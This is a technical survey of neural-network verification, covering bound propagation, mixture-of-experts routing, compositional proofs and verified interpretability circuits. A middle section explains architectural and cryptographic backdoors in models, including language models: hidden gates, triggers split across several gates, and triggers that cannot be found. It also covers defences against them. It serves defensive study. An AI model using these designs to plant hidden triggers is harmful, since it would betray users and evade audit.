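Transformers usually apply layer normalisation around each attention step. It takes the d numbers that represent a word, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The division causes trouble for a verifier because the bounds on the result can become very large when the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero.

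A simple identity prevents this. The normalised numbers sum to zero and their squares sum to at most d. If one of them is t, the others sum to −t, so their squares add up to at least t²/(d − 1). It follows that

> |t| ≤ √(d − 1)

however large the input set is and however many layers came before. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this limit to stop bounds from growing out of control in small pretrained transformers. For d = 4,096 it confines every normalised number to about ±64. Typical values are around 1, though, so a verifier that has nothing better than this limit is unlikely to prove anything useful.

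Many experiments avoid the division. In the standard models that Liu and colleagues verified, normalisation doesn't compute the variance. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers of the contest's vision transformers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so it is linear and introduces no error. A proof for such a model doesn't apply to the same architecture with ordinary layer normalisation.

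### Where to split a curve

Splitting reduces the relaxation error for a sigmoid or a product but doesn't remove it, because these functions, unlike a ReLU, are still curved after any number of splits. The position of the split also affects the bound. In the example y = x(1 − x), splitting at x = 0.5 proves y ≤ 0.25, but splitting at x = 0.4 proves only y ≤ 0.3.

In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) addressed this with GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. Before verification, GenBaB goes through many possible pairs of lower and upper limits for each nonlinear function in the model. For each pair, it finds the split that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, and stores that split in a table. GenBaB prepares this table only once per model, which took 49 seconds for a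 sigmoid network and about 13 minutes for an LSTM.

GenBaB also has to choose which value to split. Computing new bounds for every candidate would take too long, so it uses a shortcut:

1. During the first attempt at a proof, store linear bounds on each candidate value in terms of the network's inputs.
2. For each candidate, recompute the relaxations of only those operations that read it directly.
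3. Use the stored bounds to go straight from the candidate to the inputs, without passing through the layers in between.
4. Split the candidate with the best estimated result.

One split can tighten the relaxations of several operations at once. In an LSTM, the memory value feeds both a multiplication and a tanh, so splitting its range tightens both relaxations.

On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, a version with an older scoring rule and midpoint splits proved 9 of 100 properties. The new scoring rule raised this to 56, and adding the table of split points raised it to 60, so the choice of which neuron to split mattered much more than where to split it.

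The gains for gates were smaller. Shi and colleagues tested four small vision transformers, excluding cases that plain CROWN could verify or for which an attack succeeded. Of the 300 remaining cases, α,β-CROWN verified 22 without splitting and GenBaB verified 242. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 235, so also splitting the products, exponentials and divisions added seven. On two image-classifying LSTMs, which have no ReLUs, splitting raised the number of verified cases from 16 to 20 out of 100 for one and from 9 to 14 out of 100 for the other.

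Curved functions can also expose errors in verifiers. On one sigmoid network, a different verifier reportedly proved 96 of 100 images robust, but Shi and colleagues found attacks that worked on eight of the 100, so at least four of the 96 proofs appear to be wrong.

The table lists the sizes of the transformers in these experiments. The 2024 results are now history, although current tools still use the method.

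| Work | Model | Allowed change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2024 | Vision transformers with 1 or 2 layers and 3 or 6 heads | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 | 242 of 300 filtered questions proved |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Text classifiers with 1 to 6 layers, 8 heads and width 512, and the 4-layer TinyBERT | One word's vector | Verified changes up to 3.6 times as large as with the earlier method |
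| Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026 | One attention block with 4 heads and width 32, for images of clothing | Every pixel value, by up to 0.02 | 14.0% of images certified, where the model classifies 70.8% correctly |

### When the gate chooses an expert

For each token, the router in a mixture-of-experts model scores all E experts, and the model runs only the k with the highest scores.

A router with two experts can compute the same function as the two-branch network from earlier sections. Suppose the router's scores are x and −x, the experts output x and −x, and only the expert with the higher score runs. The network then outputs |x|. Switching experts at x = 0 causes no jump in the output because both experts output zero there. If 0.5 is added to the second expert's output, the network outputs almost 0 for x just above zero and slightly more than 0.5 for x just below zero. An input at the boundary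 then can't be robust with δ below 0.5, however small ε is.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for smooth routers: the model's output can change very fast if two experts disagree strongly at the boundary between them. It also reports that trained models often have stable routers and that changes in routing reduce their accuracy only slightly. These findings are encouraging for typical inputs, but verification must also cover the worst-case input.

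A verifier can either prove that the router makes the same choice for every input in the set, or cover every choice that the inputs can cause. With the original experts x and −x on [−1, 1], both choices occur. Taking the lowest and highest output of either expert over the whole set gives [−1, 1], which is sound but loose. Splitting on the router's choice adds the constraint x ≥ 0 in one case and x ≤ 0 in the other, and each case gives the true range [0, 1].

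### Counting the choices

If each of L layers has its own router, the number of ways to route one token through the model is

> C(E, k)ᴸ

where C(E, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts out of E. With 8 experts, of which 2 are active, there are 28 possible choices in each layer. Over 32 layers that gives 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶.

*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of ways to route a token through several open-weight models from 2024. Phi-3.5-MoE chooses 2 of 16 experts in each of 32 layers, which gives 120³², or about 3 × 10⁶⁶, possible routes. Qwen1.5-MoE has a third as many parameters, but it chooses 4 of 60 experts in each of 24 layers, which gives about 3 × 10¹³⁶. Dividing a model into more and smaller experts can therefore make the count much larger, even when the model is smaller.

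### Router margins

Most of these combinations are impossible for a small input set. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the set of router inputs that lead to a particular choice of experts. Each chosen expert must score higher than every expert left out. If the scores are linear functions of the router's input, each comparison is a linear inequality. With 8 experts and 2 active, 12 comparisons define each choice.

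A verifier can use those comparisons to rule out choices before it examines any expert:

1. For each pair of experts, compute a lower limit on the difference between their scores over the whole input set. This limit is the router margin.
2. If at least k other experts always score higher than a given expert, that expert never runs.
3. If an expert always scores higher than at least E − k others, it always runs.
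4. Consider only the combinations that remain.

Suppose a router activates the two highest-scoring of eight experts. The top three scores are 3.0, 2.2 and 2.1, the rest are below 1.5, and each score can move by up to 0.1. The expert scoring 3.0 is then always active, and the other active expert is one of the next two. That leaves 2 possible pairs instead of 28.

Bounding the difference between two scores directly is better than bounding each score and comparing the ranges. If the scores are 3 + t and 2 + t for t in [−1, 1], their ranges overlap, although the first is always 1 higher. This is the dependency problem again, and a backward pass from the difference avoids it here because t cancels.

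For a small enough input set, the margins settle every choice unless two scores are exactly tied at the cut-off. The model then behaves like an ordinary network with fixed experts, and the verifier can ignore the unselected ones. But a long prompt involves many choices, such as 3,200 for 100 tokens and 32 layers. Even if the margins settle 99% of these, the remaining 32 leave about 4.3 billion combinations if each has two options. An unsettled choice in an early layer also widens the bounds on everything after it, which makes later margins harder to prove.

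In tests on two open-weight models, Wang, Gao and colleagues found that more than half of the tokens changed experts when they perturbed the input. Their perturbations affected whole words, a much larger change than the tiny shifts in most robustness proofs. Router margins alone are therefore unlikely to be enough to verify properties about replacing words.

### The switch in the learned index

The contest's learned index poses a small routing problem when it is built as a tree of networks, in which the first network selects the second. Its proposers avoided this problem by replacing the tree with a single larger network. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the property to be verified limits the prediction error. For each of many input ranges, the output must stay within a matching range.

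A verifier could in principle handle the original tree. If the database key is a single number and the first network uses ReLUs, the keys that lead to each second network form a list of intervals. The verifier could find those intervals and check each second network only on the intervals that lead to it. This may be quite practical with one varying input, but in a language model the corresponding regions have thousands of dimensions and later layers divide them again.

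### Certifying mixture-of-experts models

Very little work seems to exist on certifying mixture-of-experts models. Wang, Gao and colleagues claim that CertMoE is the first certification method for such language models that takes routing into account. Its guarantees are statistical, unlike the proofs that α,β-CROWN produces.

CertMoE builds on randomised smoothing. This technique makes many copies of a sentence, masks random words in each one, runs the model on all of them and takes a majority vote. If one answer leads by a wide enough margin, changing a few words can't reverse the vote. The certificate therefore concerns the vote, and a single run of the model can still go wrong. CertMoE adds a step for routing:

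1. Run the model on masked copies and count which experts each layer uses most often for the sentence.
2. Keep a pool of the most frequently used experts in each layer, such as 12 out of 60.
3. Estimate how many words can change before the most-used experts might come from outside the pool.
4. Restrict the model to the pools and find how many words can change before the vote might change.
5. Certify the smaller of the two numbers, with a total allowed failure probability of 10%.

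The researchers then attacked the certified sentences to look for counterexamples. The table shows their results for Qwen1.5-MoE on 100 sentences from film reviews.

| Experts allowed in each layer | Sentences certified | Certificates that an attack violated |
|---|---|---|
| Most-used experts must not change | 0% | |
| 12 of 60 | 64% | 6% |
| 24 of 60 | 69% | 45% |
| 36 of 60 | 84% | 48% |
| 48 of 60 | 93% | 41% |
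| Ordinary smoothing, without a routing check | 94% | 33% |

Requiring the same experts as before is too strict, since it certifies nothing. Larger pools certify too much. A valid guarantee with a 10% failure probability should hold for any pool size, but with 24 experts the attacks violated 45% of the certificates. The researchers choose the pool size on separate validation data, which can find a setting that works well in practice but doesn't make the guarantee valid.

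One likely cause is that the pool contains the experts that the sentence as a whole uses most often, and an individual token can still go to an expert outside it. The restricted model may then give a different answer from the original, so a certificate for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the failures of ordinary smoothing to changing routes, arguing that existing certificates assume a fixed computation graph. This explanation is doubtful, because a model with a router is still a function of its input, and the basic argument for smoothing works for any function, including discontinuous ones.

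Masking is another possible explanation. If 20% of the words in a 20-word sentence are masked, a changed word remains visible in 80% of the copies. The change could reverse the model's answer in all of those copies, so even a unanimous vote would not be safe. To certify anything, the method has to assume that visible changes have a smaller effect, which the researchers estimate by sampling. If the estimate is too low, the certificate can be wrong whether or not the model has a router.

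## Proving that a suspicious branch stays closed

An attacker who can edit a model's graph can add a branch behind a gate that stays at zero on ordinary inputs. The gate opens only for a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen, and the branch then changes the output. Security researchers call this an architectural backdoor. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera system that reads number plates on a private road. A driver who wants to avoid detection publishes a model that misreads any plate with a certain sticker next to it, and the road's owner downloads the model. The owner would like a proof that no input can open such a branch.

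### Evidence on the threat

Most known backdoors are in the weights. The attacker poisons the training data or edits the trained weights, and retraining the model from scratch removes the backdoor. An architectural backdoor can survive retraining because its gate computes a fixed function with no trained weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced the idea, retrained models from scratch on a different dataset. Afterwards the weight backdoors had no effect, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to random guessing whenever the trigger was present.

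*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, is the main overview of the subject. It reports an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained on ImageNet, a large image collection. The architectural backdoor still worked in 96.2% of attempts, compared with under 2% for an ordinary weight backdoor. The survey credits these figures to Langford and colleagues, but their 2024 preprint doesn't contain them. The preprint reports 100% success for twelve designs on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. The exact percentage matters little, because an architectural backdoor isn't learned in training and so retraining can't erase it.

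Accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor either. When Langford and colleagues trained models with and without it from the same random seed, the weights were identical to the last bit.

People who read the code often miss a backdoor too. The survey overstates the evidence for this when it says that only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted sub-graph. The figure comes from eleven people in a university computer science department, five of them undergraduates, who had two minutes per model. They knew there might be a backdoor and found it in 11 of 30 reviews, but they also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 reviews of clean models. Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a later study with 14 participants. After a warning, only one of them found the backdoor in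 one model, and nobody found it in the other.

It is unclear whether anyone has used such a backdoor in a real attack. Childress and colleagues report that the company Protect AI flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. This is not a count of backdoors, because the scanner also detects other problems. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* lists several other detectors, including one for files that run suspicious code when loaded. The survey mentions 57 suspect graphs in ONNX format. It calls such findings confirmed in one passage, but in another it says that no public analysis has shown that the dormant branches can be triggered, and it treats them only as suspicious.

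A harmless model can also have a suspicious graph. Langford and colleagues point out that part of YOLOv5, a popular object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor. In July 2026 a scan published by Palo Alto Networks marked a model under NVIDIA's name as suspicious for an architectural backdoor, but that result alone is not evidence of an attack.

### The closed-branch query

Write f(x) for what the model computes without the suspicious branch, g(x) for the gate and h(x) for the rest of the branch. If they meet at an addition, the output is f(x) + g(x) · h(x), and the property to prove is

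> for every x in X, g(x) = 0.

If this holds, the whole model computes f on X, so the defender can delete the branch without changing any output for inputs in X.

A solver needs only the part of the graph that leads to the gate. Childress and colleagues put the practical limit for verifying whole networks at roughly ten million parameters, but if a gate reads only a few pixels through a handful of operations, the query is tiny even in a model with billions of parameters. If the gate reads a value from the fortieth layer, the query includes everything in the first forty layers that affects that value, and the size problems described earlier apply again.

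The two-input network from the section on bound propagation can serve as a gate. It computes p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the gate is

> g = ReLU(p + q − 2.5)

so the gate is closed as long as p + q is at most 2.5. Let both inputs range over [−r, r]. The table gives the largest value of p + q that each method allows.

| r | Intervals | CROWN, no splits | True maximum | Result with CROWN alone |
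|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | proved closed |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | unknown |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | unknown |

For r = 0.5, even intervals prove that the gate stays closed. For r = 1 it also stays closed, but as before the verifier has to split into cases to prove it. For r = 1.5 the gate can open, since the input x₁ = 1.5, x₂ = 0 gives p + q = 3 and g = 0.5. The bounds alone can't distinguish r = 1 from r = 1.5, so a result of "unknown" doesn't show whether the gate can open.

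A sigmoid gate is never exactly zero, so the property needs a tolerance that accounts for h. A gate at 0.00005 looks closed, but if h can reach 10,000, the branch can still add 0.5 to the output.

### Choosing the input set

Childress and colleagues describe the backdoor query as a local robustness check of whether an input almost identical to a normal one can open the branch. In the example, the proof for r = 0.5 is correct but gives no protection against an attacker who uses x₁ = 1.5. Similarly, a proof with ε = 1/255 may not cover a sticker on an image. The sticker changes only a few pixels, but it may change them from black to white, which is 255 times the change the proof allows.

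Alternatively, X can contain every input that the model accepts. This set is easy to specify for an image model, since every pixel lies between 0 and 1. But a gate that stays closed on all of these inputs is useless, so neither an attacker nor an honest designer has much reason to include one. Most gates therefore open on some input, and a proof over the full set will usually fail because the claim is false. The query is still worth running, because the solver may return an input that opens the gate, and the auditor can check that input for anything suspicious, such as a strange pattern in one corner.

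The defender wants X to contain all legitimate inputs and the gate to stay closed on them, or else wants the gate to open only when it should. Both goals require a definition of "legitimate", which is hard to give for the same reason that "harmless" is impossible to write as a property.

### Why testing misses narrow triggers

Suppose the gate opens only if eight pixel values are exactly right. With 256 brightness levels, a random image has a 1 in 256⁸ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) chance of opening it. At a million random images per second, finding one that does would take about 585,000 years on average.

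Realistic test images don't help much, because the attacker supplies a different kind of image. If a million realistic images leave the gate closed, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it opens for fewer than about three in a million, but only among images of the same kind.

A gradient search can find counterexamples that a solver misses, as it did for the physics models of Baheri and Laguna Peralta. But a closed ReLU gate also outputs zero for all nearby inputs, so its gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. An auditor who can see the graph can search on the value just before the ReLU. In the example, this value is p + q − 2.5, which rises steadily towards zero, where the gate opens, as x₁ grows. A more careful attacker can make this value useless for guiding the search too.

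### Verifiers that look for triggers

Some researchers express the absence of a trigger as a property of the whole network, so no one has to identify a suspicious gate first. *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) formulates this property so that ordinary verifiers such as Marabou and nnenum can check it, and any counterexample they find is a working trigger.

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, want to rule out any small stamp that sends most images to a class of the attacker's choice. Their method works as follows:

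1. Pick a few images at random, for example five.
2. For each position where the stamp could go, let its pixels take any value and compute bounds on the network's outputs for each image.
3. Use these bounds to ask a solver whether one stamp could fool the network on all five images. If the answer is no for every position, the set is free of triggers.
4. Repeat with new images until a statistical test reaches a conclusion.

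A stamp that works on 90% of images would work on all five images in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If such a stamp exists, at most about 41% of sets can be free of triggers. So if the verifier proves that clearly more than 41% of the sampled sets are free of triggers, the defender can conclude that no such stamp exists, with a small chance of sampling error. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers of ten neurons, this required between 95 and 188 sets per class.

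The guarantee covers one trigger of a known size, stamped in the same position on every image. Pham and Sun exclude triggers that vary freely with the image, because ruling those out is at least as hard as proving local robustness. Their method also found working triggers in some networks that nobody had tampered with, so finding one doesn't prove that a network was attacked.

### Gates that are harmless alone

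An attacker can spread a backdoor's condition over several branches, so that the output changes only if all their gates open together. A reviewer who opens one gate at a time sees no change in the output. Childress and colleagues note that detectors scoring each sub-graph separately miss these backdoors for the same reason.

The property must therefore cover the combination. For two gates it is

> for every x in X, g₁(x) = 0 or g₂(x) = 0

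and the solver looks for an input with g₁ > 0 and g₂ > 0. Take a single input x in [−1, 1] with

> g₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5) and g₂ = ReLU(−x − 0.5).

The left gate opens at x = 0.8 and the right one at x = −0.8, so no verifier can prove that either one always stays closed. Bounding them separately puts each in [0, 0.5] and their product in [0, 0.25], which doesn't show whether both can open at once. A joint query shows that they can't, because it requires both x > 0.5 and x < −0.5. If the right gate takes a second input z, as ReLU(z − 0.5), both gates open at x = z = 0.8 and the property is false. If the graph multiplies the gates, relaxing the product adds further error.

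The defender usually doesn't know which gates belong together. A hundred gates form 4,950 pairs, which are few enough to check one by one, but they also form about 17 trillion groups of ten. Requiring all hundred gates to stay closed would avoid checking each group, but ordinary gates have to open for the model to work. The defender can instead try to prove a bound on the total effect of all the suspicious branches on the output, which takes only one query, though a much harder one.

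The condition may even depend on other users' inputs. Servers often process several users' requests in one batch, and *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes backdoors that leak or alter data between those users. X must then contain whole batches, unless an information-flow check on the graph shows that the users' data never mix.

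### Triggers as hard as breaking a cipher

A smaller model or a faster solver reduces all the difficulties described so far, but not the one that cryptography creates. A one-way function is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. If a gate opens only when such a function of the input equals a fixed value, deciding whether the gate can open means inverting the function.

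Exhaustively searching for a 128-bit value takes about 10³⁸ attempts, or some 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts per second, even though the function needs far less arithmetic than a language model. A solver that could answer such queries in general would also break the cryptography that protects bank transfers, so defenders shouldn't expect one. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy et al., 2024) shows that transformers can contain backdoors of this type, which a defender can't trigger even with full access to the model.

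The NP-hardness of verification concerns only the worst case, but an attacker can deliberately choose that case. The defender can't tell a working trigger from a fixed value that no input produces, because proving that no input opens the gate may be as hard as finding one that does.

A narrow X can still make the query easy. If only 20 of the bits that the gate reads can vary within X, there are about a million combinations. The verifier can try them all, but the proof again covers only inputs around known ones.

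Theoretical work has found a similar limit. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies defenders with limited computing power and proves that defence is impossible if the class of possible models is rich enough to allow a model's workings to be hidden. Hidden triggers also don't need an extra branch. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses cryptography to put a backdoor in the weights, and no efficient test can tell these weights from clean ones. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a trainer who knows the secret can prove to anyone that the backdoor exists with two queries to the model, so a trigger can be easy to check even when searching for it is infeasible.

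These results show what an attacker could do, but common attacks may be much less sophisticated. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a paper from October 2026, makes this point in its title about one large group of them.

### Refusing or removing the gate

A defender who can't decide whether a gate will open can still ask why it is there. An attacker can hide the trigger with a one-way function, but the operations that compute the function remain in the graph. Draguns and colleagues accept that their backdoors are not completely undetectable to someone who can inspect the model. An auditor can list every gate, match it to the published design and reject the model if any gate has no explanation. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, and the supplier has to justify each gate.

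An attacker who doesn't know what weights the user will train has few places to put such a gate. Langford and colleagues argue that it must read something whose meaning is known in advance, such as the raw input, the final output or the features from a layer that training leaves unchanged. The auditor can trace those values through the graph and look for unexpected uses. Langford and colleagues also recommend rejecting long runs of operations without trained weights, except for known harmless ones. A list of forbidden patterns would not work, because they found over a thousand ways to build a single basic logical operation. Some drawing tools don't help either, because they show only the parts of a network that have weights.

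Another of their defences adds small trainable layers before and after the model. These distort the input, so the attacker's known trigger no longer opens the gate. The branch is still there and some other input may open it, so this defence doesn't prove that the branch stays closed.

Deleting the branch removes the need to prove that it stays closed. Ordinary test data is then enough to check whether the model still does its job. Childress and colleagues cite a case in which removing the branch reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 2% and left normal accuracy intact. If a known attack still succeeds in, say, 40% of attempts after the removal, they advise looking for further branches. Removal can damage the model if the branch shares neurons with legitimate features, and a compromised compiler can put the branch back.

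Inspecting the graph can't find a backdoor in the weights, because such a backdoor leaves every gate where the design puts it. Retraining from scratch would remove the backdoor, but few users of a large language model can afford that.

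## Proving smaller claims about a large model

When a verifier can't bound a whole model, it can sometimes handle the model one piece at a time or prove something about a small part. Other guarantees hold only with a stated probability, but they are available even for models with billions of parameters. Each option has a tradeoff that is often missing from the headline claim.

### One block at a time

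Take a model made of two blocks, with input set X. Assume-guarantee reasoning looks for a set S of intermediate values for which two statements hold:

> for every x in X, block 1 outputs a value in S
>
> for every s in S, block 2 gives a safe output

A model made of two blocks can be proved safe on an input set X through two smaller proofs. One shows that the first block maps every input in X into a set S, and the other shows that the second block's output is safe for every input in S. The verifier never has to hold both blocks in memory at once. A longer model needs one such set at every cut. S must be large enough to contain all the first block's outputs on X, yet small enough that the second block can be proved safe on all of S. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), which proposed this rule for systems that contain neural networks, names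 the choice of suitable assumptions, such as S, as the main challenge.

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, built a tool called CoVeNN that searches for S automatically. Its sets are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each value that crosses the cut:

1. Use an ordinary verifier to compute a box that certainly contains everything block 1 can output.
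2. Check whether block 2 is safe on that box, and stop if it is.
3. Otherwise, search for the most extreme outputs that block 1 really produces, which gives a smaller box.
4. Pick a box between the two and try to prove that block 1 stays inside it.
5. Where the verifier can prove only a wider limit, use the wider limit.
6. Check block 2 on the result, and go back to step 3 if that fails.

In the paper's example, the first box is [−5, 5] × [−10, 10], which is too wide for block 2. The observed outputs fill only [−2, 2] × [−4, 4]. The tool tries [−3, 3] × [−5, 5], but the verifier proves that the outputs stay within the larger box [−4, 4] × [−7, 7], and block 2 is safe on that box. Step 3 only produces a guess, so a poor search can't lead to a false proof.

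In a network with parallel branches, a cut must cross every path. A cut through the middle of a residual block requires bounds on both the copied values and the correction, so it is usually better to cut just after a merge. CoVeNN prioritizes cuts that few values cross.

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 robustness properties of seven networks, using a GPU with 24 GB of memory. NeuralSAT alone proved 14 of the properties and α,β-CROWN alone proved 11. CoVeNN proved 95 when it used NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier and 59 when it used α,β-CROWN. The deepest network had 110 layers and about a million neurons. Both verifiers ran out of memory on it, but CoVeNN split it into three pieces and proved 13 of its 20 properties. Part of this advantage would disappear on a GPU with more memory, and the largest network tested had only 706,000 parameters. CoVeNN also never returns a counterexample,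 so a property that it fails to prove may be true or false.

The method loses the correlation between the values that cross the cut. Suppose the cut in the two-branch network falls just before the merge, where the branches output p and q. Every valid box then contains the point p = q = 1, where the sum is 2, so refinement cannot prove y ≤ 1.2. A set with the slanted side p + q ≤ 1 would prove it, but CoVeNN doesn't use such sets.

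This loss compounds over many blocks. If 32 blocks each rotate a pair of values by 45 degrees, together they make four full turns and return the input unchanged. But the smallest box around a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square, so if a new box bounds each block's output, the final limits are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as wide as the original ones.

### Networks with a limited gain

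Instead of choosing sets, one can limit how much each block amplifies a change. A function has gain at most L (mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant) if

> ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The gains of successive blocks multiply. If each of 32 blocks has a gain of at most 1.5, the whole model has a gain of at most 1.5³², or about 431,000. This bound guarantees that the output moves by no more than 0.1 only if the input moves by no more than about 0.00000023. The real network probably amplifies far less, because the worst directions of all 32 blocks would have to line up to reach the bound, but multiplying the gains doesn't take this alignment into account.

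The product of the layers' gains is too high even for the two-branch network that computes |x|. The first layer turns x into (x, −x), which has length √2 · |x|, so its gain is √2. The second layer adds two numbers, which also has a gain of √2. The product is therefore 2, although |x| has a gain of 1.

A designer can avoid the growth by building every layer with a gain of at most 1. For a linear layer, the designer can divide the weights by the layer's gain or restrict them to rotations and reflections. In the two-branch network, dividing both layers by √2 halves the slope, giving |x|/2. Sorting pairs of values instead of applying ReLUs restores the full slope. The first layer gives (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second, and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns exactly |x|.

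Residual links need their own design, because x + g(x) can have a gain of 1 plus the gain of g. One solution is

> x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx), where W has a gain of at most 1.

This never expands distances. With a single input and W = 1, it is x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|.

Certifying a decision by such a network takes one run of the model. If the highest class score exceeds the second-highest by m, no change to the input shorter than m/√2 can alter the decision. However, the model has to be trained this way from the start, and it can't amplify a small but meaningful difference, such as the thin stroke that turns one digit into another. On image benchmarks, these networks have usually been clearly less accurate than ordinary ones, though larger models and more training data have narrowed the gap.

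Ordinary attention doesn't fit the scheme, because its gain has no upper limit. If two words are represented by the numbers x₁ and x₂, which also serve as their queries, keys and values, then at x₁ = 0 the first word's output changes with x₁ at a rate of ½ + x₂²/4. This gain is 25.5 for x₂ = 10 and about 2,500 for x₂ = 100. To bound the gain, a designer has to limit the size of the inputs or replace the attention formula.

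### Does the circuit match the model?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find circuits, which are subgraphs of a network's computation graph that produce a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually fix every value outside it to a constant. A circuit may be small enough to verify even if the full model isn't. But the proof then applies only to the circuit, and researchers still have to show that the full model behaves the same way.

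Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove this for small image classifiers. They place the model and a copy of the circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs differ by at most δ for every input near the chosen images. A second version of the query lets activations outside the circuit take any value they could have for nearby inputs, instead of fixing them to one arbitrary constant. Circuits that earlier methods had found by sampling failed under even tiny changes to the input.

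They also show that "every part of the circuit is necessary" is a weak claim. In their example, six nodes compute

> x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, and x₂ ⊕ x₂

where ⊕ is exclusive or, and the network combines all six with ⊕ to give x₂. The first three nodes alone also give x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, yet removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with a single node. Finding a circuit in which each part is individually necessary can take a number of proofs that grows with the square of the number of parts.

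The paired network contains the whole model, so bounding it is at least as hard as bounding the model alone. This kind of proof can show that a circuit matches the model, but only for models that a verifier could already handle.

### A verified circuit at the scale of GPT-2

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies a much larger model and leaves the gap open. The model is the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. Its task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The checks compare only the scores of those two marks.

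Somani first looked for a small circuit that already did the task, but kept finding ones that were almost right. A circuit with 17 edges chose the correct mark on 511 of 512 new prompts. For a related task with brackets, one circuit scored 255 out of 256, and the search found an exact one only when it kept all 144 heads.

He then built a circuit that a solver could handle. The model had piecewise-linear replacements for softmax and the usual activation function, and he removed all 25 normalisation layers after training, which raised the model's loss by only 0.0087. He also replaced attention heads with short fixed programs that select which earlier words to read. When he first retrained the whole model, it gave the right answers even without the programs, so he froze every other parameter and adjusted only the weights that read from and write to the program heads. The resulting circuit has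 three edges, running from the word embeddings through the first layer's feed-forward part and one program head to the scores.

Somani proved four properties of this circuit on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

- It chooses the same mark as a short reference program on every prompt.
- Prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same answer.
- Removing any one of the three edges changes the answer on 640 prompts.
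- Adding up to 0.01 to, or subtracting it from, each entry of the vector just before the scores never changes the answer.

The whole check took 67 seconds, with no measurable time spent on solver search. Once the prompt is fixed, the circuit reduces to arithmetic on exact fractions, so the first three results are essentially exhaustive evaluation. The fourth covers infinitely many vectors but follows from a formula. If the right mark leads by a margin m, and u and v are the weights that turn the vector into the two scores, the answer is safe up to a change of

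> m / (|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + …)

in every entry. The smallest value over the 1,280 prompts was 0.015. Changes to that internal vector aren't changes to the text, though, and Somani reports a short prompt outside the list on which the circuit fails.

The model also has another way of doing the task, which the proof doesn't cover. Before inserting the programs, Somani switched off the two heads he planned to replace, and the full model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The full modified model answers all 1,280 correctly, but this was found by testing and doesn't follow from the proof about the circuit.

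He could verify neural circuits directly, without inserting programs, on a model with about 8,000 parameters. Each task had only 128 possible inputs, and circuits with three and six edges passed all four checks. On a retrained copy of the model, the robustness check returned "unknown" because of the normalisation layers, and removing those layers fixed the problem.

Another option is to verify a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the circuit, instead of the circuit itself. Somani fitted small ReLU networks to two circuits from earlier work and used a solver to check whether a proposed program for each circuit always agreed with its surrogate. Both programs had matched every example in the data. The bracket program passed, but the solver found a counterexample to the quote program, a three-symbol input: an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. The program chose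 a double quote, while the surrogate and the original circuit chose a single quote.

A proof about a surrogate applies to the original circuit only where someone has checked that the two agree. The same is true of proofs about the C-RASP programs of Jiang and colleagues. They find these programs by a random search guided by examples, because existing translations from transformers work only for an idealised class of transformers.

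### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Understanding the circuit can also shorten a proof about the whole model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. The property to be proved is a lower limit on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so it concerns the average rather than the worst case.

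The models use a simple method. The attention head gives each number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, then copies what it attends to. The shorter proofs in the table use this method to skip more and more of the computation.

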